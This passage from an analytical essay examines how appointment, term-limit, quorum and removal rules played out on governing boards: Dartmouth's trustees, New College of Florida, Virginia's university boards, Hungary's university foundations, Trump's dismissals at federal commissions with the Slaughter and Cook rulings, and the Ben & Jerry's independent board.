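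Haldeman's argument explains why the board did not create more elected seats, but not why it needed eight more charter trustees. Officials said a larger board would work more effectively, which is plausible, since Dartmouth's was the second smallest in the Ivy League. But adding four elected and four charter trustees would have enlarged the board by the same number and kept the 1891 balance.

The petition trustees could not have won a majority through alumni elections alone. If every trustee served two terms, about one alumni seat would open each year, and petition candidates who won every election would have held all eight by about 2011, still two votes short of a majority on the 18-member board. Their best chance would have been for three charter seats to be empty at once. The eight alumni trustees would then have outnumbered the other seven and could have helped choose the new charter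 trustees. The expansion removed this remote risk, because 16 charter trustees can outvote everyone else on a board of 26.

Dartmouth alumni sued twice. The alumni association brought the first case, but in 2008 its members elected new leaders, who withdrew it. The second was nearly over by February 2010. The board still had 16 charter trustees, eight alumni trustees and two automatic members in June 2026, according to the college's *Board of Trustees Welcomes Four New Members* (2026).

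### Six appointments at New College of Florida

New College is a small public liberal arts college in Sarasota, Florida. The state constitution gives each state university 13 trustees. The governor appoints six, and the Board of Governors, which runs the state university system, appoints five, all for staggered five-year terms. The heads of the faculty and the student body hold the other two seats.

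On 6 January 2023 Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, announced new appointees to all six of the governor's seats on the New College of Florida board. *Governor Ron DeSantis Appoints Six to the New College of Florida* (Florida Governor's Office, 2023) described one of them, Christopher Rufo, as a leader of the fight against critical race theory. Another source, *Picks by DeSantis could lead to changes at New College of Florida* (Dailey, 2023), reported that one appointee described the aim as "recapturing higher education". Six seats were one short of a majority, but that month the Board of Governors also appointed Ryan Anderson, who ran a conservative research institute.

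The new board first met on 31 January, 25 days after the governor's announcement. It removed the college's president, Patricia Okker, and opened talks with Richard Corcoran about taking over as interim president in March. Corcoran was a former Republican speaker of the Florida House and a close ally of DeSantis, as Axios' *New College of Florida trustees replace president with DeSantis ally* (2023) reported. The trustees also elected one of the six, Debra Jenks, as chair but kept the existing vice chair, according to New College of Florida's *Statement Following the Board of Trustees Meeting January 31, 2023* (2023).

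Staggered terms slow down an appointing authority only if seats change hands when the terms end. One or two of the governor's six terms would normally end each year, so six seats can open together only if vacancies have accumulated, perhaps because members resigned or stayed on after their terms expired. A governor who delays filling expired seats can replace a whole group at once.

By January 2023, DeSantis had been governor for four years, long enough to fill about five of the six seats through ordinary turnover. The same governor was still making the appointments, but his plans for the college had changed.

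DeSantis argued that New College had failed in its mission to become Florida's leading honours college and needed to move away from "trendy ideology", according to The Capitolist's *Richard Corcoran to lead New College*. DeSantis and some trustees also discussed replacing much of the faculty. In a letter that the American Historical Association also signed, the American Anthropological Association called the appointments "an orchestrated attack on academic integrity" and objected in particular to the idea of remodelling a public college on Hillsdale, a private Christian one.

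New College belongs to the state, and Florida's voters had re-elected DeSantis two months earlier, so the governor had a strong claim to influence its direction. But trustees serve staggered terms that are a year longer than the governor's, which suggests the rules were meant to give the board some independence from him. Critics objected to DeSantis appointing the six trustees together to carry out a political programme, though his power to appoint them was never in serious doubt.

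### One governor fills Virginia's boards

Virginia's public universities have boards of visitors. The governor appoints their members, subject to confirmation by the General Assembly, the state's legislature. Members serve four-year terms and may serve two in a row. The University of Virginia (UVA) board has 17 voting members, and George Mason University's has 16.

Virginia's governors typically appoint a quarter of each university board every summer, so they have appointed every member by the end of their four-year term, as Kerley explains in Virginia Scope. Governors cannot serve consecutive terms, so each successor inherits boards appointed by the previous governor.

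Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who became governor in January 2022, kept almost exactly to this schedule. By the end of June 2024, after three summers, he had appointed 13 of UVA's 17 board members, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *In brief*. Four more appointees joined on 1 July 2025, and The Cavalier Daily's *With four new appointees, entire Board of Visitors now Youngkin-appointed* (2025) reported that he had chosen every member.

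Besides relying on vacancies, Youngkin removed one of his own appointees to the UVA board, Bert Ellis, in March 2025. In April he appointed Ken Cuccinelli, a former state attorney general, to the board.

Boards under Youngkin's appointees voted to cut diversity programmes. UVA's president, Jim Ryan, resigned in June 2025 under pressure from the US Justice Department. Ryan later wrote that the push might really have come from Youngkin, board members, the university's lawyers or some combination of them. He also disputed the account given by UVA's rector (board chair), Rachel Sheridan.

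### The Senate refuses to confirm

Democrats controlled the state Senate. On 9 June 2025 its Privileges and Elections Committee voted 8–4 against sending the full Senate a resolution to confirm eight recent appointees. The appointees were Cuccinelli, four members of George Mason's board and three members of the Virginia Military Institute's.

Virginia's constitution lets appointees start work before they are confirmed, but they must leave once the General Assembly has "refused to confirm" them. The attorney general, Jason Miyares, told the universities that the General Assembly as a whole had not acted, so the boards kept all eight appointees. Nine Democratic senators then sued the heads of the three boards.

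In *L. Louise Lucas, et al. v. Charles Stimson, et al* (2025), the Fairfax County Circuit Court considered whether a committee could refuse to confirm appointees on behalf of the whole legislature. Judge Jonathan Frieden reasoned that confirmation requires a majority in both chambers, so rejection by either one is enough. The Senate's rules send resolutions to committees and let a committee block one by declining to report it. The committee's vote therefore counted as the Senate's refusal, and so as the General Assembly's.

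Frieden accepted that this allowed eight of Virginia's 40 senators to block an appointee, but pointed out that as few as 16 can confirm one. On 29 July he issued a preliminary injunction barring the boards from recognising the eight rejected nominees. The committee rejected more nominees in August, bringing the total to ten at George Mason, seven at the Virginia Military Institute and five at UVA, according to The Cavalier Daily (2025).

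Youngkin complained that a few members of one party had removed qualified people without debate or any say from the House of Delegates or most senators. In November the Supreme Court of Virginia declined to review the injunction. Senate Majority Leader Scott Surovell announced that the court had affirmed the committee's authority. But *Virginia Supreme Court won’t intervene in Youngkin-Senate university boards dispute* (Andrews, 2025) reports that the court's brief order only refused the petition, and that the state could still go to the Court of Appeals.

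The Senate could reject appointees but could not choose their replacements. Its Democratic leaders asked Youngkin to suspend appointments and work with them to find nominees with broad support. Youngkin replied that the rejections were a "partisan campaign", Kerley reported. Neither side could install its own candidates without the other, so the seats stayed empty.

### George Mason without a quorum

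The rejections left George Mason's board with six members, but it needed eight for a quorum. The bylaws say that if the board lacks a quorum, its executive committee "shall be convened", and the rector, Charles Stimson, relied on this to keep meeting. Surovell insisted that the committee had no authority to act when the board could not, according to Jarvis in Virginia Scope.

The remaining members met anyway at an executive committee meeting on 4 December, where they unanimously approved a six-year operating plan with tuition targets and an affiliation with Patriot Labs, a nonprofit partly funded by the Department of War. *Still Without Quorum, Board of Visitors Gather for Executive Committee Meeting* (Douglas, 2025) describes faculty and students protesting in the room and then rallying outside.

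The executive committee clause weakened the quorum rule by letting the members still in office keep making large decisions. The Senate had removed more than half of Youngkin's appointees there, but the rest kept control.

UVA's board still had 12 members, all appointed by Youngkin, and was looking for a new president. Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat, won the governorship by 15 points in November 2025 and asked the board to wait to choose a president until she could appoint new members. Youngkin accused her of trying to "bully or micromanage" the board.

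On 19 December the board, which was about to lose its majority, gave Scott Beardsley, the dean of UVA's business school, a contract for five and a half years. Sheridan said UVA needed stable leadership. Whatever the board's reasons, the decision would be expensive for its successors to reverse. Dismissing Beardsley without cause could cost the university more than $3 million, according to Virginia Magazine's *Gov. Abigail Spanberger reshapes UVA Board of Visitors after turbulent year* (2026).

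### What the next governor did

Spanberger took office on 17 January 2026 and made 27 appointments that day: 12 at George Mason, ten at UVA and five at the Virginia Military Institute. Five members of UVA's board had resigned at her request, according to Information Charlottesville's *Spanberger appoints ten new members of UVA Board of Visitors* (2026), and two resignations had reduced George Mason's board to four. Her appointees immediately had majorities on both boards. On the usual appointment schedule, she could not have had a majority at UVA before July 2027.

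Lawmakers rejected more of Youngkin's appointees during the 2026 session, which created further vacancies. By August Spanberger had filled about 47% of the board seats at Virginia's 14 public four-year universities, including a few with Youngkin appointees she reappointed. A governor would normally have filled only a quarter by then. Bob Holsworth, a political analyst and former university board member, told Kerley that the number of rejections and replacements was "unprecedented".

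The Democrats said they were protecting universities from politics, citing the pressure on Ryan and the boards' failure to defend him. Text messages that UVA released in January 2026 also showed board members coordinating often with Youngkin or his senior aides. But by rejecting Youngkin's appointees, the Democrats also gave their own party's governor seats that those appointees would otherwise have held for years. Five of Spanberger's ten UVA appointees had each given tens of thousands of dollars to Virginia Democrats.

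Spanberger said she had told her appointees that their main duty was to the university's long-term strength. Another of the ten, Peter Grant, had donated only to Republicans. Holsworth did not think Spanberger's appointees were promoting a definite ideological agenda, apart from reversing some of what Youngkin had done. This is some evidence that the two governors differed, but the rules gave Spanberger at least as much power over the boards as Youngkin had.

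In spring 2026 the General Assembly passed a bill to replace renewable four-year terms with single six-year terms and require at least two years before reappointment. Senator Creigh Deeds, one of its main authors, said it was meant to insulate universities from partisan politics. Spanberger vetoed it in May. She argued that spacing out the terms "just shifts the years" and would not stop a group of appointees who intended to be disruptive (Virginia Magazine, *BOV bill hits wall*, 2026).

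The arithmetic mostly supports her. With staggered six-year terms, a governor would fill two thirds of the seats in four years instead of all of them, leaving a minority of members from earlier governors. But the governor's appointees would still reach half the board after three years, compared with two under the present rules. They would also keep their majority until three years after the governor left, instead of two, because the next governor would first fill seats held by earlier governors' appointees.

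Some university employees had wanted a different reform that would give students, faculty and staff a voting seat each. Cecelia Parks, a UVA librarian who supported it, complained that the new administration seemed content to go "back to business as usual".

### Seats for life in Hungary

Between 2019 and 2021 Viktor Orbán's government transferred many of Hungary's public universities to foundations. A board of trustees, typically with five members, controlled each university's budget, strategy and senior appointments. The government appointed the first trustees for life, and after that the boards filled their own vacancies. According to Times Higher Education's *Will Hungary rip up its authoritarian playbook for universities?*, foundations ran 21 universities by 2022. Many of the trustees were politicians or business people close to Fidesz, Orbán's party.

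This arrangement was designed to outlast the government that created it. After a normal change of government, the incoming government would have no seats to fill. Hungary's constitution also requires a two-thirds majority in parliament to change the law on these foundations, so an opposition that won a narrow majority would have been left with Orbán's trustees indefinitely.

Orbán's ministers said the universities had wanted the change and that their senates had approved it by two-thirds majorities. Wonkhe's *Nobody should believe that a party-state will spontaneously change* reports that Balázs Hankó, the minister responsible for universities, argued that state ownership made them too rigid for teaching and innovation. The argument had some merit. Corvinus University later defended an "agile" way of working and proposed a hybrid model instead of returning to the old system. But universities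 can be flexible without giving a party's allies lifetime seats on their boards. Legal scholars writing in Verfassungsblog said that boards friendly to the government sat above the universities' own self-governing bodies, "essentially extinguishing university autonomy".

The European Union could not dismiss the trustees, but from 2022 it barred foundation universities from receiving funds from Horizon Europe, its research programme, and Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges. The European Commission objected to current and former officials on the boards, to their almost unlimited terms and to weak oversight, according to Daily News Hungary's *Erasmus return within reach?*. Hungary amended its law in December 2024, but the Commission decided that the changes did not remove the conflicts of interest, partly because they did not apply to all the foundations, as Portfolio's *Hungarian model-changed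 universities remain outside of the Erasmus and Horizon programmes* (2024) reported. By then, students and researchers had lost two years of funding, but this had not changed who controlled their universities.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had promised to abolish the foundation model, defeated Fidesz in April 2026. In May the new government agreed with the Commission to make reforms, including gradually phasing out the foundations, in return for the release of €16 billion in frozen EU funds. The deadline for the reforms was 31 August, according to Times Higher Education's *Hungary ‘must change institutional culture’ in governance shake-up*.

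The government decided to replace the boards before abolishing the foundations. In July the education ministry invited applications for seats on the boards of trustees and the supervisory boards, and university senates were to help assess the candidates (Times Higher Education, *Hungary begins revamping university boards to unlock EU funding*). Márta Görög, another minister, said the government also wanted to return powers to the senates. Hankó, now in opposition, asked why the ministry needed 105 new members for foundations that would be abolished within a year (Tüske, 2026, *Hankó Balázs feltette a kérdést*).

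The new boards' work partly answers Hankó. Kovács (2026) reports in *Túlárazott szerződéseket keresnek az egyetemi alapítványoknál* that they must examine contracts, look for inflated prices, identify companies linked to the universities and find out which assets the universities had handed to the foundations. They also have narrower powers than the old boards. Kurucz-Gáspár (2026) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen* that the Commission moved later in September to restore the universities' access to Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe, and said that Hungary could again receive €4.2 billion in regional development funds.

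Magyar's government had an electoral mandate for these changes, and an open call for trustees, with a role for university senates, is fairer than picking them privately. But ministers were again deciding how to fill the boards. If the promised abolition of the foundations stalls, the universities will still depend on boards that a government reorganised to suit its own plans.

### How the changes compare with the term lengths

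The table compares what happened with what the replacement formula would predict if members left only when their terms ended.

| Change | Time predicted from term lengths | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth's charter trustees gain a majority of seats | Never, because they held a fixed eight of 18 seats | One vote in September 2007, with the seats to be filled by 2009 |
| DeSantis fills all six governor's seats at New College | Five years | One day in January 2023 |
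| Youngkin appoints UVA's whole board | Four years | Three and a half years, in July 2025 |
| Spanberger's appointees gain a majority at UVA | About two years | First day in office, January 2026 |
| Hungary's new government replaces the first trustees | Never, because they had seats for life and chose their successors | About five months after the April 2026 election |

Only Youngkin's appointments at UVA roughly followed the formula. The timing differed by six months because Virginia's board terms end in summer and its governors take office in January, so a governor makes the fourth round of appointments before the end of the fourth year.

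Hungary's trustees had the strongest formal protection, but their tenure depended on a law that parliament could rewrite. They controlled the universities for about five years, until a change of government led to their removal within months. Dartmouth's board expansion has lasted much longer because the board fills most of the seats it added, and the alumni who objected never found an outside authority willing to undo it. Baylor's trustees had protected themselves in much the same way in 1990.

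## Dismissals at regulatory commissions, 2025 and 2026

Long, staggered terms limit how quickly a new president can replace a commission's members only if the president cannot dismiss them at will. Starting in January 2025, President Trump dismissed dozens of members of federal commissions whose statutes allowed removal only for cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

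President Trump gained complete control of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in about two months. When he took office, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) recounts that he named a new chair on his first day and that the old one, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. Her resignation left a 2–2 tie. In March 2025 he dismissed both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, so two Republicans ran the commission before the Senate had confirmed anyone new.

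A Republican in Khan's seat would have given Trump a majority without these dismissals. The dismissals gave him control slightly sooner and removed the members most likely to dissent in public. Justice Sonia Sotomayor later pointed to the FTC to show that other safeguards depend on protection from removal. A president can defeat a party limit by firing everyone from the other party, and with enough dismissals could leave a commission with only its chair.

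### The arguments for and against the dismissals

On 27 January 2025, Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, a Democratic member of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) whose term ran until August 2028. He also dismissed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission and Cathy Harris of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. Members of at least eight agencies sued.

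Trump told the FTC commissioners he fired that keeping them on would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the causes for removal listed in the statute. Instead, he cited Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to the president. The administration argued that officials who use this power do so on the president's behalf, so Congress cannot stop the president from firing them.

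The dismissed members relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's limits on removal. Slaughter argued that Congress had created many agencies relying on that decision and could reasonably require a cause and a set procedure for removing some officials. She accepted that presidents could freely dismiss officials with purely executive jobs, such as postmasters. The dispute was about commissions that also write rules and judge cases.

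Lower courts reinstated several members because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding. But according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court suspended the orders reinstating Wilcox and Harris on 22 May 2025, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the government would probably show that both boards held considerable executive power. It also thought that letting a dismissed official keep using that power risked more harm than keeping a wrongly dismissed one out of office.

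The Court issued similar orders for the three consumer safety commissioners in July (SCOTUSblog, *Trump v. Boyle*) and for Slaughter on 22 September (Dwyer, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*). These orders did not decide whether the dismissals were lawful, but they gave the president most of the benefit of winning. Slaughter was out of office for most of the 15 months before the final ruling, and a victory could not have restored that part of her term. In December 2025 a divided appeals court ruled against Wilcox and Harris.

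### What the Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution puts one president in charge of carrying out the laws and that he cannot be responsible for subordinates he cannot dismiss. Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which in 1789 treated removal as part of the president's power, and on the Court's 1926 decision in *Myers*.

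In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's protection on the theory that the commission exercised no executive power. Roberts found this theory indefensible because the FTC issues binding rules, judges cases against businesses and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. Even Slaughter did not argue that today's FTC has no executive power.

The justices also disagreed about what independence had achieved. Roberts argued that shielding commissioners from the president does not free them from politics, often makes them more responsive to Congress, and makes it harder for voters to know whom to blame. Sotomayor replied that the Constitution values continuity and impartiality as well as accountability. She noted that presidents already named the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could remove members who neglected their duties, and that its priorities had changed from one administration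 to the next.

Presidents have long won commission majorities through ordinary vacancies, which supports Sotomayor on this last point. Commissions already answered to presidents, only with a delay. The Court has now held that delay unconstitutional at the FTC, but its decision offers little evidence about which arrangement produces better regulation.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that presidents would now control independent commissions' broad powers to make rules and judge disputes. Congress had granted these powers perhaps because presidents could not easily control the commissions. Congress could take the powers back, but it would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

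The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but Sherman (2026) writes in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* that its logic also covers the NLRB, the Merit Systems Protection Board and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the ruling's language was "exceptionally broad". The Court left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

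### Lisa Cook and the Federal Reserve

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, blocking Trump from firing Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors. On 25 August 2025 Trump had told Cook that he was removing her for cause. The head of the federal housing finance agency had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. Her term runs until 2038 (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook*, 2026). By late May 2026 Trump had appointed three of the seven governors, so filling Cook's seat would have given his appointees a majority.

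The government accepted that Congress could require cause for removing Federal Reserve governors, but argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause. A district court blocked Governor Lisa Cook's removal in September 2025, and the Supreme Court left her in office while it considered the case.

It ruled 5–4 in her favour on the same day as *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority reached three main conclusions:

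- Courts can review whether the president has a sufficient cause, and can keep a governor in office during the case.
- Before removing a governor, the president must give notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, though perhaps only in writing.
- The Fed's protection is constitutional because the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses kept largely free of presidential control.

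The majority did not fully define "cause". It said only that the threshold was substantial and depended partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to a governor's duties. The government wanted cause to include any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, while Cook wanted it to mean roughly what the FTC's statute had required. The Court considered the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office* (2026) quotes Roberts as writing that accepting the government's arguments would "in effect transform" the protection into at-will employment.

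The exception for the Fed in *Cook* is hard to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Sotomayor, who wanted to protect both agencies, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The majority based the exception on history, so a newer agency would struggle to qualify however much its work required independence.

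Cook's victory was also provisional, because the Court did not decide whether the allegations justified removing her. By August the administration was pursuing her removal again, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor* (2026). In October the White House set up a committee to investigate, and Cook's lawyers called it "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). On 6 November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

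The administration scheduled a hearing for 14 December 2026. Cook will not attend unless the administration changes the arrangements, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). If the committee finds against her and Trump tries to remove her again, the courts will probably have to decide whether the hearing was fair and whether the cause was sufficient.

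### Boards without a quorum

Dismissals can also stop a board from working. The NLRB has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. Two seats were already empty in January 2025, so dismissing Wilcox immediately left the board one member short. Trump could have gained a 3–2 Republican majority without dismissing anyone by filling the two empty seats, but that would have required Senate confirmation, which the dismissal did not.

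Court orders briefly returned Wilcox to office in March and April 2025. Another member's term ended that August, leaving the board with only one member. It did not have a quorum again until the Senate confirmed two more members in December, almost 11 months after Wilcox's dismissal.

Regional staff continued to run union elections and investigate complaints during this time, but nobody could decide appeals to the board. If an administrative judge found that a company had illegally fired union supporters, the company could appeal and did not have to obey the judge's order until the board ruled. Such a delay mainly helps the side that lost before the judge.

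The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats and needs four votes for most important decisions. One Republican resigned in January 2025. Trump then dismissed Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat who had stayed on since her term expired in 2007, and another Republican left at the end of April. That left three commissioners, one short of a quorum. Another commissioner left in October, leaving two. If Weintraub had stayed, the FEC would have kept its quorum for about five more months.

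The FEC still lacked a quorum at the end of 2025. Its staff could publish candidates' financial reports, but the commissioners could not open investigations, penalise violations, issue formal advice or write rules. Complaints remained pending while the five-year limit for seeking penalties continued to run.

The FTC avoided this problem because its rules define a quorum as a majority of the members in office, so its two Republicans could continue without the Democrats. This rule prevents the paralysis that mass dismissals cause under a fixed quorum, but it leaves the remaining members in control of the commission.

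The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by writing quorum rules into more statutes. The Senate could then leave a commission without the quorum it needs to act by refusing to confirm the president's nominees. This would restrain a president who wants to use the commission, but it would help one who wants it to do nothing. The Service also suggests that Congress could require a supermajority vote, which could force the president's party to win over at least one opposition member. But if the president has fired all the opposition members, the rule has no effect if it counts only members present, and it prevents any decision if it counts all seats.

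### What applies to private boards

The constitutional rule in *Slaughter* does not apply to private boards, because company directors and charity trustees do not exercise the executive power of the United States. Roberts noted that even an organisation chartered by Congress does not necessarily have that power, and gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. Private boards get their removal rules from charters, contracts and state law, so where state law allows, they can still give their members protections against removal that Congress can no longer give FTC commissioners.

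The practical effects of removal power are much the same in both settings. If removal requires a cause, the charter needs to specify what counts as cause, who decides and whether the director gets a hearing. It also matters who holds the seat during a dispute. Cook kept voting on interest rates while her case went on, but Slaughter and Wilcox had little influence left long before the courts finally ruled against them.

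A private board can often recover from a lost quorum more easily than the NLRB, which had to wait for the president and the Senate. In Delaware, the remaining directors can usually fill empty seats themselves, unless the charter reserves those seats for an outside appointing authority that refuses to fill them.

When a board is unable to act, managers who need its approval for a decision have to wait. Managers who can proceed unless the board objects are free to do as they like until someone fills its empty seats.

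## Independent boards created by companies, 2000 to 2026

A few large companies have set up outside bodies to check their conduct, and some of those bodies choose their own members. But the companies usually kept control over the bodies in other ways, such as by controlling their funding, the rules on who could serve, or whether they continued to exist. For 25 years, independent directors at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had the right to choose their successors, but then all of them lost their seats in less than six weeks.

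### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Unilever, a multinational consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and promised to preserve its social mission, which ranged from supporting family farms to opposing military spending. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, filed the merger agreement in court with *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022).

The agreement created an 11-member board with seven independent members, known as Class I directors. An outside company called Meadowbrook Lane chose two more directors, Unilever chose one, and the chief executive held the last seat. All terms lasted one year, so the board didn't have the protection of staggered terms. Instead, the independent directors relied on their right to name the candidates for their own seats. Unilever, as the only shareholder, had to elect those candidates.

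| Matter | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Candidates for the independent seats | A majority of the sitting independent directors |
| Removing an independent director | Unilever, but only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing |
| Social mission and integrity of the brand | The board had "primary responsibility" and could block some decisions, such as new products |
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if it could not agree with the board |
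| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board |
| Donations to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | The board, but after ten years Unilever could stop them if it reasonably found the foundation's work unacceptable |

Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, thought the board's permanence set the deal apart. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," he said, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

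The agreement was weaker on enforcement. The contract let two named people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, but only over matters such as staff benefits, job cuts, the company's presence in Vermont and a fund for small suppliers, and not over the social mission. Food Online (2000) described this more broadly, as a right for two directors to sue if Unilever broke the agreement. Individual directors could enforce the rules on their own appointment and removal. Otherwise, the right to enforce the board's powers belonged mainly to Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever now owned.

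### From the West Bank to the courts

The relationship broke down in 2021 after Ben & Jerry's said it would end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever later sold the trademark rights there without the board's consent. The independent directors sued in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to fund human rights groups and Palestinian almond farmers.

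The directors sued again in November 2024. They accused Unilever of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza or criticised Donald Trump, and of forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. They said a senior Unilever executive, Peter ter Kulve, told Stever in February 2024 to fix the board: "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

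In early December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive, and kept just under 20% of the shares. The directors say Magnum had assured investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

### Who lost their seats

On 15 December, about a week after the spin-off, Ben & Jerry's announced a nine-year limit on board service that counted years already served. Three directors had already exceeded it. BNN Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's ousts board chair Mittal as it sets new term limits* (2025) noted that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, had joined the board in 2007. She lost her seat at once, and Daryn Dodson and Jennifer Henderson had to leave by the end of the year.

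DiNapoli (2025) reported that the three remaining independent directors would also face removal unless they completed training, committed to the company's code of conduct and accepted the new eligibility rules by 23 December. All three were gone by 23 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), the two directors left on the eight-member board were linked to the parent company and Unilever.

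The independent directors had tried to add a colleague, Chris Miller, who used to run the company's social mission work. According to their brief, Magnum's chief executive called the appointment "excellent news", but days later Magnum rejected it under bylaws it had adopted after the appointment and applied retroactively. They also say Magnum changed the quorum rules so that the board could meet without any independent directors.

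### Was it a removal?

Magnum says the changes followed the merger agreement and standard corporate practice, and that it wanted a "refreshed" board that still had an independent majority. Term limits are common, and Britain's corporate governance code treats more than nine years on a board as a possible threat to a director's independence. A group that picks its own successors may need a term limit set by outsiders more than most boards, since no shareholder can vote out members who have stayed too long.

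According to Marrow and DiNapoli, Magnum also said that the foundation, where Mittal was a trustee, had regularly given grants to organisations in which its trustees held senior positions and received pay or other benefits. In September 2026 Magnum called her conduct as chair "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. The foundation maintains that an audit found no wrongdoing, but also complains that Unilever has never let it see the report.

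Even if the complaints about Mittal are true, they don't explain why Dodson and Henderson had to leave the board. The merger agreement banned "ineligible" directors, but it defined them narrowly as people on the board in 2000 who had tried to obstruct the sale or publicly disparaged it. It set no limit on a director's total years of service. Magnum's lawyers argue that the new rules disqualified directors without removing them. But the agreement also required Unilever to elect whomever the independent directors nominated, so refusing to re-elect a nominee seems to breach it too. In the Airgas case, Delaware's Supreme Court treated a bylaw that shortened directors' terms by eight months as a form of removal. New York law governs the Ben & Jerry's agreement, so that decision is only a useful comparison.

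Magnum has a better argument about the code of conduct, because the agreement required every director to follow Unilever's code. The directors reply that they had accepted the 2000 version, and that the new version would let Magnum inspect devices they used for company business. The agreement had no provision for removing a director who refused to sign.

The timing of the new rules also counts against Magnum. If it had mainly wanted new people on the board, it could have started the nine-year count in 2025 and let the independent directors choose replacements as seats opened. Instead, the rules immediately removed three of the people suing Magnum from the board.

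### The August 2026 ruling and the new directors

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the board's powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). He acknowledged that this finding was in tension with the authority the agreement gave the board.

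The directors had argued that their authority would be illusory if only Unilever, or a chief executive Unilever had appointed, could sue Unilever. This is a strong objection to the arrangement, but the contract listed who could enforce which clauses, and the list did not include the social mission. The Missouri Baptist Convention had also lacked standing to sue Windermere.

Castel did let the former directors challenge the new eligibility rules. They can also pursue $2.5 million that they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement, and annual payments of $2 million for the almond farmers. Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

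Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new Class I directors: Nora Benavidez, a civil rights lawyer; Michael McAfee, who runs the research and advocacy group PolicyLink; and Eva Schulte, who leads an environmental group. The company found them through an executive search, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added them improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments complied with the merger agreement.

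Under the agreement, sitting independent directors chose new ones, but by then none were left, and the agreement had no rule for filling the seats if all were empty. The choice of new directors matters a great deal because they can now nominate their own successors. All three have backgrounds that suit the social mission, and they may prove as outspoken as the people they replaced. But they know how the last group lost its seats, and if the new rules survive in court, Magnum could change the rules again.

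### The foundation's money

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation had its own trustees but depended on company money. By its own count, it received more than $68 million over 24 years. The foundation says that days after the spin-off, Magnum threatened to stop funding it unless it accepted term limits for trustees and restrictions on criticising Magnum. By July 2026 the foundation was warning that its operations were at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). In August Ben & Jerry's said it intended to replace the foundation.

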